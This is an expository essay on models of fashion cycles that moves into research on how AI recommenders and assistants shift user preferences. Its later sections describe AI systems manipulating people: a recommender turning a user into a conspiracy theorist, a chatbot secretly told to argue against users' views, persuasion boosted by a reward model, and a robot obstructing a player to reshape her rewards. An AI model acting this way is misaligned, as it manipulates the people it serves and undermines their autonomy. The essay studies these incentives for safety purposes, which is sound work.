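Matsuyama's Nonconformists simply like to differ, but in Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (1995), people follow fashion to meet the right partners. Coelho, Klein and McClure describe the model in detail in *Fashion Cycles in Economics* (2004) in order to attack it. People are either high types or low types, where "type" could mean education, social skill or something else that others can't see directly. Everyone wants a high-type partner, and high types want one most. The current design is useful only because it determines whom people meet, since they are matched at random within their own group, either owners or non-owners.

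To illustrate the cycle with invented numbers, suppose a third of people are high types. A high-type partner is worth $90 to a high type and $30 to a low type. A low-type partner is worth nothing to either type.

1. With no design, everyone has a one-in-three chance of a high-type partner. That chance is worth $30 to a high type and $10 to a low type.
2. A designer launches a design at $80. High types buy it, because without it they would meet only low types. Low types don't, because it could bring them at most $30. High types now always meet each other.
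3. Having sold to all the high types, the designer cuts the price to $10, and the low types buy as well. Everybody owns the design, so owning it no longer tells anyone anything.
4. The designer launches a new design at $80.

Pesendorfer gave the same outline in *Response to "Fashion Cycles in Economics"* (2004): a fashion good works as a signal only while its price is high enough to keep low types from buying it. The types are fixed, and so is everyone's wish for a high-type partner. The design people want changes because the same design attracts different owners as its price falls.

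The abstract of the 1995 article announces conditions under which a ban on fashion would make all consumers better off. The example shows how this is possible. At the launch price, a high type gets a partner worth $90 for $80, a net gain of $10, and a low type gets nothing. Under a ban they would get $30 and $10, as in the first step. In general, if high types make up a share *s* of the population and a high-type partner is worth *H* to them, they are better off under a ban at the launch stage when the price *p* satisfies

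$$p > (1-s)H$$

In the example, that means any price above $60. The designer can charge up to $90, because a high type who refuses to buy will meet only low types. At a price between $30 and $60, a ban would help the low types and hurt the high types. Once everyone owns the design, they meet at random as they would under a ban, except that they have paid for it. This comparison covers one round at a time. In the full model, a design lasts for several periods, so the comparison also depends on how quickly its price falls.

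The designer is not one of the "consumers" and would lose from a ban. Pairing high types with each other also creates more total value, an average of $30 per person in the example, compared with about $17 when people meet at random. Fashion hurts consumers because the designer takes most of that value. Pesendorfer suggested that sumptuary laws, which reserved certain clothes for the upper classes, could be efficient because they would sort people without the expense of new designs. Low types would still do worse under these laws than under a ban.

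Coelho and colleagues object to nearly every part of Pesendorfer's model. The model assigns partners by a rule, but people choose their company. People also value clothes for warmth or beauty, and high prices mostly reflect fabric, construction and the maker's reputation, while the design costs little to copy. In the eighteenth century, dressmakers sent a doll in the season's Paris fashions as far as Boston and St Petersburg, so even then no designer could keep a style exclusive for long. In the model, a high type will pay more for a design when more high types wear it, whereas a fashionable guest is usually unhappy to find another woman in the same dress. Coelho and colleagues also complain that Pesendorfer dropped "the desire for change" from a quotation of Simmel, which made Simmel's theory seem to be only about class.

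In his *Second Reply to Coelho, Klein, and McClure* (2005), Pesendorfer answered that they attack simplifying assumptions without asking whether changing them would change the results. That is a reasonable defence of the rule for assigning partners, since the basic story only needs owners of a design to be more likely to meet each other. It works less well for the assumption that nobody can see what a person wore in earlier periods. If people could remember who bought the last design at $80, those buyers would already have proved their type and would have much less reason to pay for the next one.

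Fearon thinks the argument explains some cycles, especially in expensive designer clothes. He doubts it can explain chokers, tattoos or grunge music, where no firm sold the style at a high price before selling it cheaply. He also notes that a classic suit signals wealth as well as the latest Armani does, so a wish to look rich doesn't explain why styles change. The argument also has difficulty with styles that pass from low-status to high-status people. Bellezza and Berger (2020) point out that some high-status people wear ripped jeans or shoes patched with duct tape, and that some expensive restaurants serve macaroni and cheese.

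### Copying what other people like

Matsuyama and Pesendorfer both treat people's basic preferences as fixed, and Di Giovinazzo and Naimzada criticize most models of fashion for doing the same. In *The Logic of Fashion Cycles*, Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2012) instead assume that people copy each other's preferences as well as each other's clothes. A woman might copy her friend's blue coat, her friend's liking for blue coats, or both.

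In the simplest version there is one item, and each person either likes it or doesn't and either wears it or doesn't. People meet in pairs, and one may copy the other. Two things make copying more likely. A person who likes blue coats is more willing to copy someone who wears one. And a person who wears a blue coat without liking it is more willing to copy someone who neither wears nor likes one, and so to give the coat up. Blue coats become more common as long as

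$$g\,L\,W > h\,I\,N$$

*L* is the share of people who like blue coats but don't wear one, and *W* is the share who wear one, whether or not they like it. *I* is the share who wear one without liking it, and *N* is the share who neither like nor wear one. The numbers *g* and *h* measure how much the two effects raise the chance of copying.

Suppose *g* and *h* are equal, 60% of people like blue coats, 1% wear them, and wearers are as likely as everyone else to like them. Then *LW* is about 0.006 and *IN* is about 0.002, so the coats spread. Suppose that later 65% of people wear blue coats but most of those wearers no longer like them, with *L* at 5%, *I* at 50% and *N* at 30%. Then *LW* is about 0.03 and *IN* is 0.15, so the number of wearers falls.

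The liking for blue coats fades because of whom people copy. Someone who likes the coats readily copies people who wear them, and can pick up indifference from wearers who don't care about the coats. Someone who is already indifferent copies wearers less readily, so she is less likely to pick up the liking. As the coats spread, wearers therefore pass on indifference faster than liking. Once few people like the coats, few copy their wearers, and the coats disappear too.

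In this version, whether a fashion spreads depends on how many people like the item at the start, not on how many already wear it. Acerbi and colleagues conclude that a promotional sale can get many people to wear an item without starting a fashion. However, the share of people who like the item can only fall in this version, so the researchers needed a larger version to explain where likings come from. In the larger version, each person has many traits and likes or dislikes each trait to some degree, and people copy those whose traits they like overall. A liking can then spread because the people who have it are popular for other reasons. A trait can also stay common without being liked much. They suggest the name George as an example, since people associate it with George Washington, George Harrison and George Clooney.

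In simulations of this larger version, changes in how much people liked a trait came before changes in its popularity, by about 20% of the trait's lifetime on average. That would be two years for a style that lasts ten. When a style is most popular in the simulations, people already like it less than they did before. Acerbi and colleagues had no data on how much real people liked anything.

Acerbi and colleagues had data on what people chose: first names given in the United States from 1880 to 2006, and registrations of 154 dog breeds with the American Kennel Club from 1926 to 2005. In both datasets, most names or breeds stay rare while a few become very popular, and those that rise quickly also tend to fall quickly. They compared their model with two others, one in which people copy each other at random, and one in which people copy those of higher status and drop traits that they share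 with people of lower status.

| Model | Most traits stay rare, a few are common for long | Fast risers fall fast |
|---|---|---|
| Copied preferences | Yes | Yes |
| Random copying | Yes | No |
| Status | No | Yes |

Random copying fails the second test because a trait's future depends only on how common it is now, not on how quickly it became common. The status model fails the first test because, in that model, high-status people abandon anything that becomes common, and the rest soon follow. It can produce a brief fad, but it has trouble explaining the lasting popularity of names like Mary and John, or of a tie knot that men have worn since the early twentieth century.

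The results are stronger evidence against random copying than against status explanations in general. The status model was simple, with no prices or designers, and Acerbi and colleagues accept that a more elaborate version might fit the data better. First names are also not sold, so Pesendorfer's model was never likely to explain them.

### Evidence from eight million albums

Music gives a more direct test, because researchers can measure how similar two styles are as well as how popular they are. *Fashion and Art Cycles Are Driven by Counter-Dominance Signals of Elite Competition* (Klimek, Kreuzbauer and Thurner, 2019) uses a database of almost eight million albums released between 1952 and 2015, sorted into 422 styles, with the instruments on each album listed. Two styles count as similar if they use similar instruments, with less weight on instruments like guitars that appear almost everywhere.

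Klimek and colleagues wanted to distinguish between three explanations of fashion cycles. Elites might drop a style once others copy it, as Simmel thought. The next popular style might come from a random source. Or outsiders might challenge the elite with a style deliberately unlike the elite's, as postmodern architects used showy ornament against modernists who wanted form to follow function. They call this last explanation counter-dominance signalling. In it, elites enjoy being copied and don't drop a style because others have taken it up.

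The main tests compared the ten most popular styles in a given year with less popular ones, usually over the next five years:

- Less popular styles became more like the popular ones, which is evidence of imitation.
- If elites flee from imitators into new styles, the popular styles of five years later should resemble today's fast-growing newcomers more than today's popular styles do. The data showed no significant sign of this (*p* = 0.68), except in folk music.
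- The newcomers were more unlike the popular styles than randomly chosen unpopular styles were. The chance of so large a difference under the random explanation was below one in a hundred million.

The last result is strong evidence against random change, and it held up when the researchers measured similarity in other ways. The evidence of imitation was weaker under those other measures. The case against status-seeking is weaker still, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. The tests also identify the elite by the popularity of its style, measured by the number of albums musicians released. A small group of high-status listeners could abandon a style without showing up in such data. Klimek and colleagues write that counter-dominance may not be the only explanation.

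### How far the evidence separates the models

Random copying fits the evidence worst, since it fails on names, dog breeds and music. The simple theory that the masses copy elites, who then move on to something else, also does badly, though none of these studies tested Pesendorfer's version, which includes prices and designers. The music results fit Matsuyama's idea that some people choose whatever the majority doesn't. But Klimek and colleagues didn't test his model, and their outsiders want followers, which his Nonconformists would rather not have. They also didn't test the theory that people copy each other's preferences.

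Popularity data alone may not show which model is right, because the models differ most in their assumptions about people's psychology. Surveys that tracked liking and ownership separately over several years could show whether liking peaks first, but that result would not single out Acerbi and colleagues' model. In the worked example of Matsuyama's model, Nonconformists also turn against Blue almost a third of a cycle before its popularity peaks. Preferences probably change before popularity does wherever people take time to act on them. A better test would be to ask people whether they would still want an item if everyone around them gave it up.

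The data are also better evidence that tastes rise and fall than that they come back. Klimek and colleagues use "cycle" for one style replacing another, and their examples run from rock and roll through soul and disco to house music, without returning to the start. Matsuyama's population has to return to Blue because Red is the only alternative. With hundreds of names or musical styles available, an old one may never become popular again. Some do return, as thick heels did after about twenty years. In Acerbi and colleagues' simulations, some traits rose several times, either by chance or because influential people took them up again.

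### A coat in two colours

Nora buys a new coat every five years and can choose blue or red. The coats cost the same and are equally warm. She is a Conformist in the worked example's population, where people replace their coats every five years on average. At that rate, a full cycle takes about four and a half years, so her preference reverses about every two years and three months.

Year 1 begins when Conformists have just turned to blue. Nora prefers blue until early in year 3, then red until the middle of year 5, then blue again. If she buys coats after exactly 1, 6 and 11 years, she buys blue every time. Judging by her receipts, she seems to have always loved blue, although she has spent almost half of that time wishing that her coat were red. If she also browses coats online between purchases, her clicks will show the changes in preference that don't appear in her receipts.

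Nora's three receipts are also consistent with other motives. She might buy blue because the people she hopes to meet wear it and others can't yet afford it, as in Pesendorfer's model, where the two coats would have different prices. Or she might have come to really like blue through her friends, and could lose that liking in the same way. If she moved to a town where nearly everyone wears red, the Conformist would want a red coat as soon as she arrived. The status-seeker would want to know who wears red there and what it costs. If she had come to like blue itself, she would still want blue, at least until she had spent some time with her new neighbours.

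## How AI systems change the preferences they serve

Nora's preference for blue or red depends on what the people she sees are wearing. Recommendation systems choose many of the people and things that someone like Nora sees, and AI assistants tell her about others. Both can therefore change what she prefers, even if nobody designed them to.

An AI system influences a person's preferences if those preferences develop differently with the system than they would have without it. This influence can be good, as when a tutoring program gets a child to enjoy algebra, or bad, as when a chatbot talks her into a conspiracy theory.

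### The dynamic-reward model

Carroll and colleagues make this definition exact with their dynamic-reward model. Unlike an ordinary Markov decision process, it allows for several reward functions, because the person who gives the scores can change. It has five parts:

- States *s* describe the outside world, such as the videos on a person's screen.
- Cognitive states *q* describe everything in the person's mind that affects how she judges things, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
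- Actions *a* are the things the AI system can do.
- Reward functions $R_q$, one for each cognitive state, score every action in every situation.
- A transition rule gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action:

$$P(s_{t+1}, q_{t+1} \mid s_t, q_t, a_t)$$

The rule covers *s* and *q* together because a single action can change both the world and the person. Each reward function also covers times when the person will be in a different state of mind, just as a sober man can have a view about how a bartender should treat him once he is drunk.

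In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step, say once a day. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his ordinary state or stays in it. Bob scores each day as follows:

| Bob's state of mind when he judges | System shows conspiracy theories | System leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
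| Ordinary | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Over three days, ordinary Bob would give 30 points to a system that always left him alone and −300 to one that always showed him conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he would give the first −300 and the second 300. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. If one were, the developers could simply use it.

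To determine whether the system has influenced Bob, they compare it with an inaction baseline, a policy of always doing nothing. The natural reward evolution is how Bob's reward function would develop under that policy. It is a set of probabilities, since people also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose Bob's friends give him a 2% chance each month of permanently becoming a conspiracy theorist. Without the system, he has a 22% chance of becoming one within a year. A system that raises the monthly chance to 5% raises the yearly chance to 46%, so it influences him. A system that lowered the chance to zero by keeping him away from his friends would also influence him.

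An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it changes how a person's reward function would naturally evolve. For example, a recommender trained on Bob's own daily ratings would do best over three days by converting him on the first day. If even one optimal policy left his natural development unchanged, there would be no such incentive.

An objective can create an influence incentive even if changing people is only a side effect. For example, rewarding a system only for choosing at random creates one if its choices happen to change people's tastes, although the system gets no reward for changing them. Earlier definitions left out such cases, and some researchers assumed that side effects are usually less harmful than direct influence. A definition that includes side effects is safer, but it probably also covers most useful systems, so an influence incentive doesn't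 by itself mean that something has gone wrong.

### Adding the mind to the state

An engineer might reply that the model is more complicated than it needs to be. If Bob's scores depend on his state of mind, developers can include his state of mind in the description of the situation and go back to a single reward function:

$$R\big((s_t, q_t),\ a_t,\ (s_{t+1}, q_{t+1})\big)$$

On the day the recommender turns ordinary Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he scores its action at −100 before the change and at 100 after it. The longer description includes both states of mind, but someone still has to decide which score to use.

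The developers could score each day by the preferences Bob has when it starts. The first day then scores −100 and the second scores 100. But ordinary Bob would also score the second day at −100, even though he will spend it happily watching conspiracy theories. This method leaves out that score, which may be the most important one because it is Bob's judgement of being manipulated, made while nobody is manipulating him.

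Carroll and colleagues also prove that once developers have decided how to score whole histories, they can always rewrite the problem with one fixed reward function, if necessary by including the full history in the state. Using a single reward function therefore doesn't settle which Bob should judge, because such a function can express any answer to that question.

A second example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her on the couch. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores it at 100, even for times when she is tired again. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, although others would say the trainer should respect what Diana says now. A rule that uses only the scores and the transitions must treat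 the two cases the same way.

One could object that the examples leave out what distinguishes them, such as whether the system deceives anyone. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that developers could collect all the relevant information from people in practice. Their doubt seems justified for a social media feed, which affects people's hobbies, politics and travel plans.

### What doing nothing means

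The definition of influence also needs a baseline, and it is often unclear what counts as a system doing nothing. A personal trainer can stay silent, but a feed has to show something. Social media researchers have compared platforms' algorithms with a feed that puts the newest posts first, a random feed, another recommender and no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues, in another example about clickbait, treat showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

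The choice of baseline can change whether a recommender appears to have raised or lowered a preference. Suppose that after a year with a video recommender, 40% of users prefer true crime to comedy. The share would have been 35% if the platform had shown the newest videos first, 30% if it had shown random videos, and 45% without the platform, because people would have watched more television. The recommender therefore raised the share by 5 percentage points compared with showing the newest videos first, raised it by 10 compared with showing random videos, and lowered it by 5 compared with having no platform.

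It is even harder to measure how a system changes preferences when everyone already uses it. The company could switch it off for a random group of users, but their friends would go on using it, and people's tastes depend partly on their friends. If the company switched it off for everyone, there would be nobody to compare them with. Either way, users would start the experiment with tastes that the system had helped to form over years. Like the coffee drinker in von Weizsäcker's example, people who stop using a recommender may not end up with the preferences they would have had if they had never used it.

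Carroll and colleagues still think the baseline is useful for theory, and they advise more caution where the baseline is hardest to define. Experiments can avoid part of the problem by comparing two versions of a system, but they then measure one version's influence relative to the other, which may be very different from its influence relative to a world without either.

### Wants, beliefs and company

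A reward function that developers learn from someone's behaviour also reflects her hunger, mistakes and false beliefs. A person who has just eaten breakfast turns down a second one, and a weak chess player may look as if he is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a change of belief as a change in the reward function, but they think the two are very hard to separate.

The difference matters because it affects how lasting the change is and what could undo it. Suppose Nora starts the week preferring a blue coat and, after shopping with the help of an AI assistant, ends it preferring a red one. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

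- The assistant told her that the red coat is warmer. It has changed a belief, and she will want the blue coat again if she finds out that they are equally warm.
- The assistant praised red coats until she came to like red for its own sake. It has changed what she wants, and accurate information about the coats won't change it back.
- The assistant changed her feed so that most of the people she sees wear red. She wants to match other people, as she always has, and she will go back to blue if her feed does.

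Real cases will often combine several kinds of influence. A feed full of cheerful people in red coats might make Nora think the coats are comfortable, get her used to the colour and change her idea of what everyone is wearing.

Kanwal and Tran argue that on digital platforms, preferences spread less by direct persuasion than by patterns in what people see. They cite an experiment in which researchers added simple software agents to a network of people. The agents encouraged only certain pairs to cooperate, but cooperation rose in the network as a whole.

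### How a feed could start a fashion cycle

Matsuyama's fashion game shows how much a change in whom people meet could do by itself. β measures how often Conformists and Nonconformists meet each other. Suppose Conformists make up 60% of the population (θ = 0.6) and people mostly see each other's clothes through a feed. Suppose also that a change in the ranking algorithm raises β from 0.55 to 0.8, perhaps because the company running the feed wants people to see a wider range of others.

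| | β = 0.55 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconformists among the people a Conformist sees | 45% | 73% |
| Conformists among the people a Nonconformist sees | 65% | 86% |
| Result | Settled custom | Perpetual cycle |

Before the change, all the Conformists wear blue and all the Nonconformists wear red. Conformists see blue on 55% of people and Nonconformists see it on 65%, so neither group has any reason to switch.

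After the change, a Conformist sees only 27% of people wearing blue, so she immediately prefers red. Nonconformists still prefer red until fewer than 58% of Conformists wear blue, which takes about six and a half months if people reconsider their colour once a year on average. The Nonconformists then start moving to blue, and about eleven months later the Conformists begin to follow them. From then on, the population approaches the cycle in the previous section, in which each group reverses its preference about every five and a half months.

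Nobody's type has changed. With this mix of types, the custom gives way to a cycle once β passes 0.6, so raising β from 0.59 to 0.61 would have been enough to start the cycle, while raising it from 0.65 to 0.9 would have left the population cycling as before. A company that lowered β from 0.8 to 0.55, by showing people more of their own type, would end the cycle and bring back a fixed custom.

This example illustrates a mechanism and is not a finding about real platforms. Real people don't fall into two types that choose between two colours, and changing the ranking would affect much more than how often the types meet.

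The illustration also shows a gap in the definition of influence. If developers treat the clothes in Nora's feed as part of the outside world, her reward function is always "match the people I see". By the formal definition, the new algorithm hasn't influenced her, although she now changes her mind about coats twice a year. If they treat her current ranking of blue and red as part of her cognitive state, the algorithm has influenced her. Carroll and colleagues note that anyone who learns reward functions in practice has to decide where the mind ends and the world begins. A company that checked only whether its users' basic wants had changed could miss this kind of influence.

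### Conversations designed to persuade

Most of the experimental evidence is about political attitudes, which combine beliefs with wants, so a change in attitude isn't always a change in preference.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 8.3 points more when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points more when models were told to use facts and evidence. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

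The persuasion seems to have worked largely by changing beliefs. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some of the new beliefs were probably false.

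Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Developers use reward models of what people like in a similar way. The method raised the persuasiveness of two open models by 2.3 points on average, and it made a small one about as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Developers can therefore make models more persuasive by rewarding influence, at least with people taking a paid survey.

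Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

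The effects on attitudes and on behaviour showed little correlation. It was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Giving people information about the issue had the largest effect on their attitudes and the smallest on signing. In an exploratory analysis, the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, and raised signing mainly among those who already had.

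Many of the new signatories probably favoured the petition already, and the conversation got them to act. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour, such as a developer who saw only the signatures, might conclude instead that many more people had come to favour it. People also signed straight after the conversation, in a survey that paid them to take part, and signing took little effort. The result is weaker evidence of what they would do a month later, or of how they would make a decision like changing their diet.

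### Persuasion in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a persuasive chatbot on people who were using it for their own purposes, because people rarely choose to spend seven minutes with a chatbot that is trying to change their politics. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against each person's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

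Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: about zero to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In terms of a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation had an effect of about 21 percentage points, and the hidden persuasion had an effect of about 1 point, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The hidden persuasion also had no detectable effect in weekly surveys taken during the eight weeks.

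Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform for all three groups, which raised that share to 60% by the end. But the chatbot still raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

But the rarity of persuasive messages only partly explains the small effect. After adjusting for who received a persuasive message, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for the subject received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, but they were no more persuaded. The messages were also short. The sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words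 per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before. This is weak evidence, because people who talk to a chatbot about money in a given week may differ from those who don't. In a side experiment before the main one, participants were assigned to discuss social media with the chatbot. Those whose chatbot spoke positively about it were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media than those whose chatbot was balanced, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a full conversation on a subject seems to have a more lasting effect than passing remarks.

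The hidden persuasion had a larger effect on what people thought of the chatbot than on their views about basic income. People exposed to it rated the chatbot as more biased than the group that kept the ordinary version did, and they were 0.113 standard deviations less willing to go on using it. That is closer to a change in preference than anything the study found about basic income. During the eight weeks, however, they used the chatbot about as much as everyone else.

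These results are reassuring about a company that quietly adds a political instruction to a chatbot, but less so about influence that nobody intends. The ordinary chatbot served as the baseline, so if it also changed people's views over the eight weeks, it would have done so in every group and the experiment couldn't have shown it. The instruction was also deliberately restrained, and the researchers didn't train the models to persuade.

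Training on users' ratings might discourage a system from openly persuading people, but not necessarily from influencing them. When Velez and colleagues used a reward model as a stand-in for users' preferences, it scored the replies with hidden persuasion 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages.

### Changing what people see

Experiments that change social media feeds have had mixed results. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two experiments on Facebook and Instagram published in 2023. Nyhan and colleagues showed users less content from sources that shared their politics, and Guess and colleagues showed users fewer reshared posts. Neither change made users' attitudes less polarized.

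Other experiments have changed the kinds of posts people see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes one that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the platform's help. When the extension moved up posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, it increased affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and the other). Moving those posts down reduced it.

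*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 adult social media users. Survey companies recruited the participants between July and October 2024, and the researchers used surveys and records of what people did on the platforms. They designed four of the algorithms to reduce polarization, for example by showing people posts that challenged political stereotypes, and the fifth to add news. According to the paper's title, polarization fell without a loss of engagement. The control group kept each platform's usual ranking, so the study compares two ways of running a feed and can't show whether either is more polarizing than having no feed.

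These findings may not conflict. Seeing fewer posts from one's own side is different from seeing fewer hostile posts, and seeing fewer hostile posts might have more effect on how people feel about their opponents. Warmth towards a group is closer to a preference than support for a policy is, but it too can depend on beliefs. Someone might warm to her opponents because she has learned that they are less extreme than she thought.

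### Evidence from real conversations

Assistants can also affect people when no experimenter has told them to be persuasive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with AI assistants for distortions in a person's view of reality, value judgements and actions. An assistant distorts someone's view of reality when it limits their ability to see the world accurately, for instance by confirming medical misinformation or paranoid beliefs. As part of the method, an AI grader reads a conversation and classifies the assistant's reply by whether it supports or resists the distortion.

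The category of value judgements in this research comes closest to the worry that AI changes what people want. However, the grader judges what the assistant wrote, and a transcript can't show what the user would have valued without the assistant. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her sister is selfish, and it confidently agrees. The assistant may have changed how much she values the relationship, or she may already have made up her mind. To measure influence as Carroll and colleagues define it, researchers would need to know how her view would have developed if she had never asked.

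The same difficulty arises with dependence. Kanwal and Tran write that people can come to depend emotionally on AI therapists and romantic partners as their main source of support. Someone who used to prefer an evening with friends and now prefers one with a chatbot has clearly changed her preference, especially if her friends are as available as before. But people who are drifting away from their friends may also be more likely to start talking to a chatbot, so her case alone doesn't show which change came first.

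## Aligning to revealed preferences: the first, the current or the last

Revealed preferences are the easiest target for alignment because companies already record them. The argument that they are also the right target has three premises: people know best what is good for them, their choices are good evidence of what they prefer, and a company that overrides those choices is paternalistic.

### Testing the argument on Nora and Alice

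On any given day, nobody knows better than Nora, the coat buyer, which colour she wants, which fits the premise about self-knowledge. She is worse at predicting what she will want later, and her coat has to last five years. When she buys blue in year 1, a shop with good sales data might predict that she will prefer red by year 3. Alice is a harder case because her first request was itself a claim to self-knowledge. If she knows best what is good for her, that supports refusing the burger as much as ordering it.

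AI developers rely most on the premise that choices are evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual model, called Boltzmann rationality, in which people tend to choose what they prefer but make random mistakes. The probability that someone chooses option *c* rises with its utility *u*(*c*):

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta u(c)}$$

The number β measures how reliably Nora picks what she likes. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she picks her favourite more often. Suppose a blue coat is worth 1 more to her than a red one. She chooses blue 73% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 3.

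However, her choices depend only on β multiplied by *u*. If β were −1 and red were worth 1 more than blue to her, she would also choose blue 73% of the time, because she would tend to pick the coat she liked less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations can't rule out this possibility. Nobody thinks people really shop this way, but rejecting the idea requires general knowledge about people that we can't get from a record of choices.

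Nora's receipts have a simpler problem, which is that they leave out the years she spent wishing for red. Alice's record contains two conflicting choices. Her order shows what she wants for dinner, and her earlier instruction shows what she wanted her assistant to do about such orders.

The charge of paternalism is strongest when a company substitutes its own opinion for the customer's. A shop would deserve the charge if it refused to sell Nora a blue coat because she would soon want a red one, but not if it told her about the coming change and then sold her the coat. Alice's assistant has to override one of her two requests. The premise counts against a company that decides by itself what Alice should eat, but it doesn't favour either request.

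### Whose ratings to add up

A developer who accepts all three premises still has to choose whether the system should serve Alice's preferences as they were at the start, as they are at each step or as they are at the end. Carroll and colleagues argue that developers who never consider this choice still make it through the way they collect ratings. In their dynamic-reward model, $R_{q_0}$ is a person's reward function at the start, $R_{q_t}$ is the one she has at step *t*, and $R_{q_H}$ is the one she has after the last step.

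| Objective | What the system maximizes, on average | Training that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{q_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | Learning a reward model once, then training a system on it over long interactions |
| Real-time reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{q_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | Training a recommender to maximize total clicks over time |
| Final reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{q_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | Asking judges to compare finished answers, as in RLHF |
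| One-step reward | $R_{q_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ at each step, ignoring later steps | Choosing each recommendation for its immediate click |

The matches in the last column are approximate. For example, Carroll and colleagues also list RLHF under one-step reward, because developers usually train a language model on one answer at a time.

### Initial reward and the unhappy poet

A system trained on initial reward can't raise its score by changing a person's ratings, because only her original ratings count. This makes initial reward look safe, but it also means the system ignores any good reasons she later finds for changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, a therapy chatbot user who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers learn his preferences. A chatbot trained to maximize his initial reward would probably encourage those patterns, even if he would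 have come to question them without it.

This is lock-in, where the system holds a person to preferences he would otherwise have left behind. Bob, from the previous section, is another case. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him again if he recovers. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because a locked-in Bob would give the same answers each time.

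Carroll and colleagues also describe a video game in which a player and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onion deliveries and one plate delivery. The player earns a bonus for the tasks she enjoys, and she enjoys a task more after doing it. Suppose she starts out caring only about plates. Delivering a single onion would move her halfway towards caring only about onions, so a robot that maximizes her initial reward does best to stop her from putting an onion in the pot, even when the onion would raise their score.

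Initial reward can also lead a system to change the preferences it was supposed to serve. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue this ambition until his AI assistant encourages him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates every step of it at −10. If each step is a year, and Derek would initially have given 10 points to each year as a poet and none to any other year, then ten years of poetry are worth 100 points by his initial ratings and −100 by his ratings at the time.

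If he rated each year at −1,000 instead, the best policy for initial reward would still keep him writing. So there is no limit to how much a person can dislike the life this objective produces.

Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, and many people think some ambitions are worth years of unhappiness. That is a good reason for the assistant to help him start, but a much weaker reason to keep pushing him once he has tried the life and turned against it.

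### Real-time reward and Bob

Under real-time reward, the person rates each step as they live through it. A Derek who hated poetry would lower the total reward every year, so the assistant would do best to leave him alone. But a system can raise the total by turning the person into someone who gives higher ratings.

In the soup game, a player who cares only about plates can earn one bonus point per soup, and a player who cares only about onions can earn three. A robot that maximizes the player's real-time reward therefore does best by blocking the plates until she gives up and starts carrying onions.

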